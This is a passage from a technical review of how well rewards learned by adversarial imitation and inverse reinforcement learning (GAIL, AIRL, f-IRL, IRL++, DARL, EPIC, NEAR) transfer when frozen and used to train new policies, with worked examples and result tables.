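A learned reward can be good even if its returns correlate poorly with the true returns. Shaping subtracts the starting state's potential Φ from the return, so if episodes start in different states, it can change the correlation without changing the optimal policy. Gleave and colleagues compared a sparse reward with a shaped version of it in a task where a point moves along a line towards the origin. The distance between the returns was 0.56, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.37. Correlating the rewards step by step works even worse if the learned reward is an advantage function,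 because in a deterministic task the advantage is zero at every step of an optimal expert's trajectory, however much the true reward varies there.

A high correlation doesn't show that a reward is good either. In Hopper, a constant reward gives a return proportional to episode length, and the true return grows with length too, so the two can correlate strongly. A mixture of expert and random trajectories can also produce a high correlation because the reward separates the two groups, even if it ranks the trajectories within each group at random.

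Recent work often uses rankings instead. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, define the trajectory alignment coefficient (TAC), which applies a standard rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b, to pairs of trajectories:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rewards rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X and Y each count the pairs tied under only one of the two rewards. TAC ranges from −1 to 1, and with no ties, a TAC of 0.72 means the two rewards rank 86% of pairs the same way. In infinitely long episodes with discounting, shaping does not change the rankings as long as the trajectories start in the same state or, when comparing distributions of trajectories, those distributions have the same starting-state distribution.

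*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses TAC instead of retraining, partly because training any policy in its environments takes a lot of resources. It also argues that TAC tests how a reward ranks all the trajectories in a set, while retraining tests only the top of the ranking. Testing the whole ranking is useful for judging whether a reward is accurate overall, but it is a weakness for reuse. Training a new policy means searching for the behaviour with the highest reward, and one overrated behaviour at the top can ruin the policy while hardly affecting the average over pairs.

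The source of the trajectories also matters here. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) computes TAC on trajectories from the training run itself. If most of those trajectories came from policies near the final one, this would be a lenient test for a discriminator, because a policy-dependent reward is most reliable on such trajectories.

### Reward consistency

Luo and colleagues proposed a measure called reward consistency. They train a new policy on the frozen reward and, after each update, estimate its return under both that reward and the true one. Reward consistency is the share of updates on which the two returns moved in the same direction.

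Take five policies with true returns of 10, 14, 13, 20 and 25, and learned returns of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 4:

| Update | Change in true return | Change in learned return | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | +4 | +1 | yes |
| 2 to 3 | −1 | +1 | no |
| 3 to 4 | +7 | +1 | yes |
| 4 to 5 | +5 | −1 | no |

The consistency is 2/4 = 0.5, about what guessing would give, but the same two lists have a correlation of 0.68 and a TAC of 0.53, both clearly positive. Correlation depends on the overall trend, which is upward in both lists, while consistency depends only on how neighbouring policies compare.

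Comparing policies before and after each update makes sense for an algorithm that learns by small updates, but it ignores the size of each change. The disagreement over a loss of 1 counts as much as the one over a gain of 5. Once learning levels off, the real changes become smaller than the error in estimating a return, so the signs of the measured changes become partly random. The agreement rate is also imprecise when there are few updates. If each agreement were an independent coin flip, the standard error would be 0.25 with four updates and 0.05 with a hundred.

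Consistency should also be compared with the constant-reward control. In Hopper, a constant positive reward could score well, since longer episodes raise both the learned and the true return. In episodes of fixed length, the same reward would score 0 rather than 0.5, because the learned return never changes and Luo and colleagues' formula counts a tie as a disagreement. Finally, the measure covers only the policies visited in one training run, while their stated ideal is agreement about every pair of policies under every dynamics.

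### The EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, to compare rewards without training a policy and without penalising shaping. It first converts each reward R to a standard form:

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')]

Here S and S' are random states and A is a random action, all independent. Suppose R includes the shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s). The −Φ(s) cancels with the Φ(s) from −R(s,A,S'), and the γΦ(s') cancels with the −γΦ(s') from γR(s',A,S'). The last term removes what remains, so every shaped version of a reward has the same standard form.

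EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. It converts ρ to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). Equivalent rewards have distance 0, uncorrelated ones 0.71 and exactly opposite ones 1.

A small distance limits how much true return an agent can lose by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one. In finite environments, the loss is at most 16K‖R‖/(1 − γ) times the distance, where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward and K is the largest factor by which either reward's optimal policy visits a transition more often than the coverage distribution does. The bound also applies under changed dynamics, provided the coverage distribution includes the transitions those policies visit there. But with γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 1,600K‖R‖, so the guarantee is weak unless the distance is tiny.

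EPIC can also fail badly when the transitions it is computed on have poor coverage. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze task. It is identical to the true reward except near one remote state, where it is higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on a random policy's transitions and 0.00005 on an expert's, but 0.397 on a mixture of the two, which reached the remote state more often. Policies retrained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward.

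The standard form evaluates R on random combinations of states and actions, some of them physically impossible. This is a problem for learned rewards, though not for hand-written ones, because a network's output on such combinations is extrapolation. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) proposes a variant, DARD, that uses a model of the environment's transitions to keep the comparison closer to the reward's training data. The transition model may itself have to be learned.

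A large EPIC distance doesn't prove that retraining will fail. EPIC tests whether two rewards are equivalent under any dynamics, which is a stricter condition than retraining in the source environment requires. An advantage function that takes only s and a has the old dynamics built into it, so the standard form does not cancel its shaping. Its EPIC distance from the true reward can therefore be large even though retraining on it in the source environment would produce a good policy.

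### Testing without the true reward

When a reward is learned from human demonstrations, there is usually no true reward to score it against. Steps 1 to 3 of the retraining test still work, but a person has to judge the resulting behaviour. TAC can help because Muslimani and colleagues designed it to compare a reward with a person's ranking of trajectories. In their study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between reward functions for a simple task. Access to TAC led to a 41% increase in how often they picked rewards that trained good policies. The study was small, and it did not test discriminators.

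The trajectories that a person ranks to test a frozen discriminator should include some from policies retrained with it as the reward. Demonstrations and the imitating policy's trajectories alone would leave out the behaviour that a retrained policy finds by optimising the reward, where an error in the reward would do the most damage.

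## Results of retraining in the original environment

Retraining in the original environment should be easier than transferring the reward to a new one because the dynamics stay the same. If retraining fails even though the algorithm can learn the task, the likely reason is policy dependence, meaning the reward was reliable only for policies close to the last one the discriminator trained against.

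Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) argue in *f-IRL* that a discriminator's reward is non-stationary, meaning it changes throughout training, and is useless for training a new policy from scratch. The paper is inconsistent about AIRL. Its introduction applies this criticism to both GAIL and AIRL, but a table comparing methods lists AIRL among those that recover a reward.

### Rewards from GAIL-style training

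Sapora and colleagues tested the claim on a learner built on GAIL. For each simulated robot, they trained an expert for 50 million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, and gave the learner 100 of the expert's trajectories. The learner also used PPO, and its discriminator received only states. They then trained new policies from random weights on the final learned reward in the same environment, with five seeds.

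On Ant, a four-legged robot, the new policies ended with a negative true return. On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, they stopped improving before they reached the expert's level. Sapora and colleagues suspect that these policies were stuck in local optima and that more training would not have helped. PPO did much better in the same environments on rewards from their modified procedure, which averages several discriminators, among other changes, so the failures were probably not due to PPO.

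The correlation between the final reward and the true reward on the states the learner visited was −0.02 with one learner (standard error 0.09) and 0.14 with five. Shaping can also lower a step-by-step correlation, so the failed retraining is the stronger evidence.

Two other studies tracked the learned reward during imitation. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) extended AIRL to several agents learning at once and compared it with a similar extension of GAIL. In a task where three agents had to reach three landmarks together, the GAIL version's reward correlated strongly with the true reward early on but much less later, while the AIRL version's stayed highly correlated. In a competitive task, the correlations averaged 0.45 for GAIL and 0.69 for AIRL, so GAIL's reward still contained some information about the task.

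In *RILe*, Albaba, Christen and colleagues (2024) found a larger decline on a simulated humanoid robot learning to walk. Every 10,000 steps, they correlated GAIL's reward with a hand-written reward for speed and stability, using only the latest data. The correlation began positive but soon turned negative and stayed negative. They suggest that the discriminator saturates during training and stops responding to small improvements. Both studies show that GAIL's reward gets worse as a measure of performance, but neither retrained a policy on it, so they don't show what a new policy would learn.

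Ni and colleagues looked at a frozen GAIL reward in a much simpler setting, where a point starts in the corner of a square room and should visit every part of the room equally often. The area near the start is easy to reach, so a suitable reward should increase with distance from that corner. The rewards from f-IRL and a maximum entropy method both did. GAIL's discriminator gave a different pattern, which Ni and colleagues say does not lead to even coverage.

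### Retraining on AIRL's reward

In the main retraining test in *f-IRL*, Ni and colleagues trained new policies to convergence on the rewards from three methods, each given a single expert trajectory. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards randomness as well as return. The three methods were their own f-IRL, AIRL, and a maximum entropy method that fits a reward by maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations.

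f-IRL also uses a discriminator, but the discriminator's output is not the reward. In each round, the method does the following:

1. Train the policy on the current reward network, with an entropy bonus.
2. Train a discriminator to tell the expert's states from the policy's.
3. Use D/(1−D) to estimate how much more often the expert visits each state than the policy does.
4. Adjust the reward network so that trajectories through states the policy visits too rarely earn more.

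When the policy matches the expert, the ratio in step 3 is one everywhere, so step 4 no longer changes the reward network. The network keeps the reward it has learned, whereas GAIL's reward becomes flat.

The table gives true returns as a fraction of the expert's, both for the imitating policy and for a new policy trained on the frozen reward. For f-IRL, both sets of figures are averages over its three versions.

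| Method | Policy | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | Imitating | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| AIRL | Retrained | not tested | not tested | −0.03 | not tested |
| Maximum entropy | Imitating | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Maximum entropy | Retrained | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| f-IRL | Imitating | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| f-IRL | Retrained | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |

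A frozen reward can train a new policy. On Ant, the retrained policies beat the original imitation policies, perhaps because they could train to convergence on a reward that no longer changed.

The AIRL result is much less informative. Ni and colleagues retrained on AIRL's reward only for HalfCheetah, because imitation had done so badly on the other robots. Even on HalfCheetah, the imitating policy had reached only 19% of the expert's return. The −0.03 therefore shows only that a failed imitation run produces a bad reward.

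AIRL's failure to imitate may also be specific to this implementation. *f-IRL* reports that its version of AIRL, rewritten to use SAC instead of TRPO, did poorly even after a great deal of tuning. In Albaba and colleagues' experiments, AIRL scored 3,014 on Hopper and 4,823 on Walker2d, which would be roughly 84% and 90% of the scores of the experts in *f-IRL* (about 3,593 and 5,344). Albaba and colleagues gave AIRL 25 trajectories, but *f-IRL* found that AIRL did not improve when the number increased from 1 to 16.

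Albaba and colleagues also report what looks like successful retraining. They trained AIRL on Humanoid, froze its reward, and trained new policies while adding random noise to their actions. The new policies scored 5,005 with mild noise and 4,967 with strong noise, compared with 5,623 for AIRL's imitating policy without noise. The noise changes the dynamics somewhat, so this should be harder than retraining without noise. Albaba and colleagues were proposing a competing method, so they had no incentive to make AIRL look good.

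Despite those scores, the retrained policies may have learned little more than not to fall. The true reward in this version of Humanoid includes 5 points for every step the robot stays upright, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a robot that stood still for a whole episode would score close to 5,000. A constant positive reward might have taught the policies to stay upright, but the comparison does not include one as a control. The same doubt applies to the rewards from RILe, the paper's own method, which led to scores of 5,201 and 5,196.

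### A hidden preference in robot-arm tasks

Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* by separating the part of the reward under test from the task itself. They used Meta-world, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as reaching past a wall or closing a drawer. They gave the learner the task reward and hid only a preference about how the arm should move.

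They tested two such preferences. One was for the gripper to move at a target speed, with a penalty proportional to how far its speed was from the target. The other was for a target total action size, measured as the sum of the absolute values of the motor commands. The experts optimised the task reward plus one of these preferences.

The discriminator has AIRL's form, with the known task reward r_task added to the learned function f:

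D = exp(f + r_task) / (exp(f + r_task) + π(a|s))

Since r_task already covers the task, f needs to represent only the preference. After imitation, Glazer and colleagues froze f and trained a new SAC agent on r_task + f.

In the first experiment, all 60,000 demonstrations came from one task with one target position. The imitating agent learned to move at the preferred speed, but a new agent trained on the frozen f did not, even with the same task and target. The result was similar for action size and on two other tasks. All the agents completed the task every time, so the new agents lacked only the preferences that f was meant to teach. For the speed preference, the correlation between f and the true preference reward was 0.18.

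Changed dynamics can't explain this failure because the environment stayed the same. A difference in how f was scaled may have contributed. During imitation, Glazer and colleagues multiplied f by the fraction of the maximum task reward that the agent earned at that step, so f had little effect until the agent could do the task. The new agent received f at full strength from the start. This difference is unlikely to be the main cause, though, because their later experiments used the same procedure and succeeded.

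### Demonstrations with several targets and tasks

In the second experiment, Glazer and colleagues learned each reward from experts with five different targets in the same task, using 10,000 trajectories per target. They then trained new agents on targets that the experts had not used, and on other tasks. In each table cell, the first number is the new agent's speed divided by the preferred speed, from the runs with the speed preference. The second is the agent's action size divided by the preferred action size, from the runs with the action-size preference.

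| Reward learned on | Reach past wall | Press button over wall | Close drawer | Push back | Coffee button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach past wall | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.40 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.60 | 0.40 / 0.54 | 0.25 / 0.58 |
| Press button over wall | 0.36 / 0.60 | 0.82 / 0.91 | 0.50 / 0.58 | 0.31 / 0.60 | 0.21 / 0.59 |
| Close drawer | 0.34 / 0.59 | 0.48 / 0.53 | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.35 / 0.63 | 0.24 / 0.57 |
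| Push back | 0.25 / 0.56 | 0.25 / 0.56 | 0.20 / 0.51 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.22 / 0.55 |
| Coffee button | 0.28 / 0.58 | 0.32 / 0.57 | 0.35 / 0.54 | 0.38 / 0.58 | 0.91 / 0.92 |

Within a task, retraining now worked fairly well, with ratios between 0.82 and 0.93. The reason seems to be the variety of targets. More data can't explain the improvement, because these runs used 50,000 demonstrations in total, fewer than the 60,000 in the failed run with one target.

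On other tasks, the agents appear to have learned almost nothing from the rewards. The ratios there average 0.33 for speed and 0.56 for action size. In a later experiment, agents trained on the task reward alone reached about 0.40 and 0.52 of the preferred values, though the comparison is rough because they were doing a different task. It's surprising that the rewards didn't carry over. Neither preference depends on the task, and the one for action size doesn't even depend on the state, so a function that had captured either preference would have worked on every task. Glazer and colleagues attribute the failure to training on a single task, which they say lets f pick up task-specific behaviour and spurious correlations.

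They therefore trained one shared f on six tasks with five targets each, and tested it on a held-out task. Each task has its own policy, and every discriminator adds its own known task reward to the same f. To lower the loss on all the tasks at once, f has to represent something their experts have in common.

| Agent on the unseen task | Gripper speed | Success in the speed runs | Action size | Success in the action-size runs |
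|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, trained on the true preference | 0.81 | 100% | 2.95 | 100% |
| Task reward only | 0.32 | 100% | 1.57 | 100% |
| Task reward and shared f | 0.69 | 98.9% | 2.75 | 99.9% |
| Multi-task AIRL, whole reward learned | 0.11 | 67.5% | 1.30 | 63.5% |

The control agent, trained on the task reward alone, shows how the arm moves without any learned preference. Retraining with the shared f closed about 76% of the gap between this control and the expert in speed and 86% in action size. The correlation between f and the true preference reward was 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for action size.

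Varied demonstrations alone were not enough. The multi-task AIRL baseline, which had to learn the whole reward for each task, did worse than the task-only agent even though it also received demonstrations from the test task. Knowing the task rewards made it possible to combine the tasks because the remaining part of the reward was the same in all of them. Someone with demonstrations of several tasks but no task rewards would therefore lack the conditions under which this method worked.

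The reported speeds and action sizes are averages, which could hide errors. The true preference penalises every step at the wrong speed, so an arm that alternated between too fast and too slow could have the right average and still earn a poor return. The high correlations make this less likely but don't rule it out.

### How the tests differ from published GAIL and AIRL

Most of these researchers were proposing a replacement for the method that failed, so they had more reason to tune their own method carefully than to tune the baseline. This matters most for the AIRL result in *f-IRL*, because another group got much better imitation from AIRL. It matters less for Glazer and colleagues, because the algorithm that failed was their own. It failed when trained on a single task and target, and succeeded once they varied the demonstrations.

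The rewards that failed also differ in form from the published ones. Sapora and colleagues gave their discriminator only states, whereas Ho and Ermon's discriminator for GAIL also receives actions. They also replaced TRPO with PPO and penalized steep gradients to keep the discriminator stable. Their conclusion about conventional algorithms includes AIRL, but they tested only the GAIL-based learner. Adding actions to the discriminator might change how badly retraining fails, but it is unlikely to solve the problem, because the formula for the optimal discriminator gives a flat reward at convergence either way.

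Glazer and colleagues' f takes the state, action and next state, and they did not split it into a reward and a shaping term as AIRL does. In theory, an unsplit f should be enough for retraining in the source environment, but only if the discriminator reaches its optimum and the new policy gets a matching entropy bonus. Their failure with one target doesn't contradict the theory, but it is evidence that training in practice does not always meet these conditions.

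### Reusing a discriminator to rank answers

Choosing among a model's answers is a less demanding use of a frozen reward than retraining. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a variant of AIRL to train a language model on expert demonstrations of step-by-step reasoning. The researchers sampled 16 attempts at each problem, scored each by its average learned reward, and selected the highest-scoring one. In 26 of 27 settings, this gave more correct answers than picking one of the 16 at random.

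If the reward had been constant, all 16 attempts would have tied and the ranking would have done no better than chance. The reward therefore still held useful information after training, at least for this variant of AIRL. But random choice is a weak baseline. If 40% of a model's attempts are correct, a reward that picks a correct one 42% of the time beats it. Majority voting, which returns the most common final answer, needs no learned reward. In the same study, ranking by reward helped with few samples, but with more samples the best method was a majority vote weighted by the reward.

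Ranking can work with a less accurate reward than retraining can, mainly because ranking doesn't push the model toward answers the reward overrates. Suppose the reward greatly overrates one kind of wrong answer, and the model writes such an answer once in 100,000 attempts. With 16 attempts per problem, the chance that one appears is at most 16 in 100,000, so ranking can hardly ever return it. In retraining, once a new policy produces such an answer, further training could make that kind of answer the usual one.

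The attempts also come from a model that can already solve some of the problems, so the reward never has to guide a model that can't yet solve any. Ranking compares only finished attempts at the same problem. Adding a constant to all their scores, or multiplying the scores by a positive number, doesn't affect the ranking, but making either change to a reward can alter the result of retraining.

Several methods for training language models with adversarial rewards keep updating the reward along with the policy. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) jointly trains a model that writes answers and a critic that tries to distinguish them from an expert's. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) describes AIRL-S, another method that trains its reward model and policy together. AIRL-S adds a separate reward for correct final answers, so strong results from it would not show how good a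 policy the learned reward could produce by itself.

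## Why the final reward misleads a new policy, and what repairs it

A discriminator that has trained a good policy can still produce a bad one when its final version is reused as the reward for a new policy. Researchers attribute this to two features of the training loop. The discriminator keeps adjusting to the latest policy and loses what it learned from earlier ones. The policy also takes only a small step on each version of the reward, so the loop never tests what happens when a policy is fully trained on one version.

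### Forgetting the early policies

Luo and colleagues describe the discriminator's task as continual learning. At iteration i it must distinguish the expert from policy π_i, and at the next iteration from a slightly different policy. Neural networks that learn tasks one after another often abruptly forget the earlier ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A policy with random weights behaves much like π_1, so retraining starts where the final discriminator is least reliable.

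They tested this on HalfCheetah by running GAIL and saving the discriminator every 5 iterations. They also trained a separate policy on the true reward and kept the data from each iteration, so the behaviour ranged from incompetent to skilled. They then scored all this data with every saved discriminator.

The early discriminators were good at recognising poor behaviour as non-expert. The converged ones were not, but they were better than the early ones at recognising skilled behaviour as non-expert. As a result, they rewarded poor behaviour more than skilled behaviour.

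The two findings are closely linked because a discriminator that learns to tell a skilled imitator from the expert also gives the imitator less reward. When it classifies a pair as non-expert, it gives the pair a D below 0.5, and so a reward −log(1−D) below 0.69. The early discriminators rank behaviour sensibly partly because they misclassify skilled behaviour as the expert's, so a more accurate classifier isn't always a better reward.

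The term "forgetting" may also put too much blame on the network. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* points out that the discriminator learns to separate the expert from the current policy, not from all other behaviour. Even a network that forgot nothing could minimise that loss and still score early behaviour inaccurately. A larger network doesn't seem to help either. When Sapora and colleagues widened the reward network's layers from 128 units to 512, its correlation with the true reward fell from 0.14 to −0.02.

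The HalfCheetah experiment covers only one robot. Its behaviour came from a policy trained on the true reward, and a policy trained on the discriminator might visit quite different states. Luo and colleagues also retrained policies in the original environments of four robots. GAIL's imitating policies had reached 97% to 108% of the expert's return, yet its final reward did not bring a new policy to the expert's level on any of them. This is better evidence than the AIRL result in *f-IRL*, where imitation had failed.

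### Putting the early policies back into the reward

One repair is to keep data from every past policy in a replay buffer. Another is to average the rewards from discriminators saved during imitation, as Luo and colleagues do in DARL (dynamics-agnostic discriminator-ensemble reward learning).

The earlier one-state task shows the effect of both. The expert takes three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The last policy favors the first action slightly too much, with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. Suppose the only earlier policy was uniform and contributed half the data in the buffer. The table shows what a new policy learns from each frozen reward, assuming optimal discriminators, AIRL's conversion and an entropy bonus of weight 1.

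| Frozen reward | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final discriminator only | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| One discriminator trained on both policies' data | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Average of the two policies' discriminators | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

Neither repair recovers the expert exactly, but both put the actions back in the right order.

The buffer and the average differ more on behaviour that only the early policies showed, such as falling over at once. If the expert never falls this way, the optimal D for these falls is zero as long as the buffer still contains some of them. The average also includes the late discriminators, whose values for these falls are arbitrary, so the early discriminators have to outweigh the late ones.

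Early discriminators can often outweigh late ones when their rewards are averaged, because they tend to be confident and −log(1−D) has no upper limit. Suppose an early discriminator gives skilled behaviour a D of 0.95 and poor behaviour 0.05, so the rewards are 3.00 and 0.05. A late one reverses the order, with D at 0.4 for skilled behaviour and 0.6 for poor, so the rewards are 0.51 and 0.92. The average reward is still higher for skilled behaviour, at 1.75 compared with 0.48. But if imitation converges quickly and training continues, late copies of the discriminator accumulate. With these numbers, poor behaviour gets the higher average reward once early copies make up less than about 12% of the total.

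In the original environments, new policies trained on DARL's reward reached the expert's level on every robot except Hopper. DARL also has a component that removes information about the dynamics from the discriminator's input. Hopper did better with that component turned off, and HalfCheetah could still learn without it, which suggests that the averaging was responsible for the success. Saving discriminators more often also helped on HalfCheetah.

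The evidence for the buffer is more mixed. The ordinary baselines in the DARL experiments already had a buffer of 100,000 samples, about ten iterations' worth, so a buffer of only recent samples was evidently not enough. Luo and colleagues also tried a buffer of 5 million samples, enough to hold those from all 500 iterations. Under changed gravity, this larger buffer improved reward consistency on three robots but lowered it on HalfCheetah.

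*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also uses buffers, and updates the discriminator several times per policy update. The extra updates should give the current policy a less noisy reward, but they don't make the discriminator's reward less dependent on its training data, so the buffers are more relevant to reuse.

### What the imitation game guarantees

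Theory often treats imitation as a zero-sum game between a policy π and a reward f. Sapora and colleagues write it as

min over π, max over f: J(π_E, f) − J(π, f)

Here J(π, f) is the expected return of policy π under the reward f, and π_E is the expert. Episodes have a fixed length, and f stays between −1 and 1. The reward player chooses f to maximize the expert's return minus the policy's, and the policy player chooses π to minimize that difference.

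The classical approach trains a policy to completion on each reward, which Sapora and colleagues call the dual version of this game. GAIL and AIRL use the primal version, which alternates small steps.

The standard theory assumes that both players have low regret, meaning that over many rounds each does almost as well as the best single choice in hindsight. After N rounds, let f̄ be the average of all the rewards. Let π̄ be the mixture that picks one of the N policies at random for each episode. If ε is the sum of the players' average regrets, and if the expert's policy and the zero reward are both allowed choices, then

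J(π_E, f) − J(π̄, f) ≤ ε for every reward f

J(π, f̄) − J(π_E, f̄) ≤ ε for every policy π

By the first line, the mixture of policies is nearly as good as the expert under any allowed reward, which is a guarantee about imitation. By the second, no policy beats the expert by more than ε under the average reward. Neither line limits how far a policy can beat the expert under f_N, the last reward, which is the one people usually freeze.

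Suppose the expert takes each of two actions half the time. If the policy takes action 1 too often, the reward favours action 2. The policy then takes action 2 too often, and the reward favours action 1. A new policy trained on the reward frozen at either point, without an entropy bonus, would learn to take one action every time. The reward averaged over the cycle could be zero for both actions.

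A zero reward satisfies the second line but is useless for retraining. Retraining also requires the reverse, that policies that score well under the reward behave like the expert. The game doesn't guarantee this even at an exact equilibrium.

AIRL has a stronger result for some tasks, but the result holds only at an equilibrium. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* warns that AIRL's alternating updates may never reach that equilibrium.

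The theory gives another reason to favor DARL's average. DARL averages snapshots spaced evenly through training, so the result resembles f̄ more than the last discriminator does. The resemblance is loose because neural networks don't meet the theory's assumptions. Luo and colleagues justify the average by appealing to forgetting instead.

### Training the policy further on each reward

Training a policy to completion on each reward helps expose the reward's mistakes. Suppose a reward scores a robot too highly for sliding along on its knees. A fully trained policy may discover this, and the next reward update then uses its data to lower the reward for sliding. If the policy takes only small steps between reward updates, it may never get near that behaviour, and the mistake stays hidden until someone trains a new policy on the frozen reward.

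The dual version also trains a policy for every reward, so a researcher can keep the reward whose policy best matched the expert. *f-IRL*, whose frozen rewards trained new policies well, takes the dual approach too.

However, more policy training can also make a reward worse for new policies. This happened with the rewards that McKinney and colleagues learned from comparisons, and the same could happen here. If training continues from an already competent policy, the reward is trained on more competent behaviour but still on none from policies early in training.

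*BC-IRL* (2023) adjusts the reward so that a policy trained on it matches the demonstrations better, whereas maximum entropy methods concentrate high reward around the demonstrations. In difficult tests of generalisation, BC-IRL achieved more than twice the success rate of the baseline methods.

*Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) warns that a policy can do well on AIRL's learned reward and badly on the true one. To try to prevent this, it keeps the adversarial loop and adds a supervised loss to the discriminator's objective.

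### IRL++ and policy resets

Sapora and colleagues wanted to keep the low cost of small steps while making the final reward good enough for retraining. Their modified procedure, IRL++, makes three main changes:

1. A buffer keeps trajectories from all past policies, which addresses forgetting.
2. Five discriminators train on data from five different policies, and their average output is the reward. A state that one discriminator overrates by accident may get a sensible score from the others.
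3. At random moments, the procedure resets a policy to fresh weights. Resets become less likely as training goes on.

Resets address both causes. They expose the discriminator to new policies again, and they repeatedly test whether the current reward can train one. Sapora and colleagues describe resets as a gradual move from the dual version of the game to the primal one.

To see which changes mattered, they measured how well the final reward correlated with the true reward on the states the learner visited.

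| Procedure | One learner | Five learners |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GAIL-style training | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Plain training with a buffer | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Plain training with resets | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| IRL++ without resets | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| IRL++ without a buffer | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| IRL++ | 0.41 | 0.67 |

With five learners, resets alone give almost the full improvement, and removing them hurts performance most. The effects are not additive, since IRL++ without resets still includes a buffer but does worse than plain training with a buffer. The results for one learner are less certain, with standard errors mostly around 0.1.

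Correlation may overstate the benefit of the resets. If they make the learner visit a wider mix of good and bad states, the reward can correlate better just because those states are easier to tell apart. The retraining curves are more direct evidence, and IRL++ also does better on them, though new policies learned slowly on Walker and Ant.

IRL++ needs more computation than plain training, mainly because it has five learners. The published settings imply about 50 million environment steps per learner, so five would need about 250 million unless they shared environments. DARL's average needs no extra steps during imitation, but it has to store about 100 small networks and run all of them whenever it computes a reward.

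### Rewards that are slow to learn from

A reward can have the right optimal policy and still be impractical. If a robot gets a reward only when it reaches a distant goal, a new policy may wander for a long time before it receives any useful feedback. Potential shaping can provide earlier feedback without changing the optimal policy.

The imitation game does not select for a well-shaped reward. Sapora and colleagues use shaping without discounting, with a final term that brings the potential back to its value at the starting state, so the shaping leaves every policy's return unchanged. It therefore doesn't change the difference in returns that the discriminator is trained to increase.

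The optimal value function V* would be an ideal potential, but researchers have to estimate it. An estimate from a strong policy's training is likely to be accurate only in states that strong policies visit, and a new policy needs guidance in other states.

Sapora and colleagues instead search directly for a potential that makes learning fast. They call the combination of IRL++ and this search EvIL. It uses evolution strategies, a method that improves a set of parameters by trying random changes:

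1. Add random noise to the potential network's parameters to make 64 variants.
2. For each variant, train a policy from scratch on the learned reward plus shaping.
3. Score the variant by the area under the learning curve, which is larger when the policy improves sooner.
4. Move the parameters towards the variants that scored well, and repeat.

The search doesn't need the true reward, because the learning curve measures return under the learned one. With 300 generations, the search takes 19,200 training runs. The paper's appendix gives 600 generations, which would double that. Each run covers only the beginning of training, which is the first 20% for Hopper and Walker. For Ant and Humanoid, the runs were twice as long in the last 100 generations as in earlier ones.

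The evolved shaping improved retraining on all four robots. Policies trained with it matched or exceeded the expert on Hopper and Humanoid, and on Ant they scored thousands of points above those trained on the plain reward. Shaping with the value function from the expert's training helped on Ant but hindered learning on the other three. This fits the concern about states that strong policies don't visit.

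Evolved shaping can't correct a reward whose optimal policy is wrong. It may even help a new policy find the wrong behaviour sooner, because the search selects for fast progress on the learned reward. EvIL therefore repairs the reward with IRL++ before shaping it.

The search also uses far more practice than it could save in one retraining run. Sapora and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the search for cases where a cheap simulator can run it before expensive real-world training. The shaping must then remain useful despite differences between the simulator and reality.

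### Fixed rewards without a discriminator

Another way to avoid policy dependence is to learn the reward from demonstrations alone, before any policy exists. Several recent methods do this for simulated humanoids. The usual baseline for these methods is adversarial motion priors (AMP), which is similar to GAIL. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) describes AMP's discriminator as a classifier of motion samples, such as short histories of poses and velocities.

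*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* adds different amounts of random noise to the expert's state transitions, then trains a network whose gradient points from each noisy transition back towards the original. The network's output, called an energy, is high near the demonstrations and decreases with distance from them, so it can serve as a reward. Training with a lot of noise makes the reward useful for movements far from the expert's.

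NEAR learns this network once and then freezes it. A new policy starts with the version for large amounts of noise, which gives broad guidance, and moves to more precise versions as it improves. If it gets worse, it can return to a broader one. The policy's reward therefore still changes during training, but the network doesn't depend on any earlier policy.

The comparison with AMP is informative about reuse because every NEAR policy trains from scratch with a frozen reward network, while AMP's discriminator keeps adapting to the policy it is training. The table gives the average error in the humanoid's pose, in metres, at the end of training, from five runs of each method.

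| Motion | Expert clips | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Mummy-style walk | 1 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

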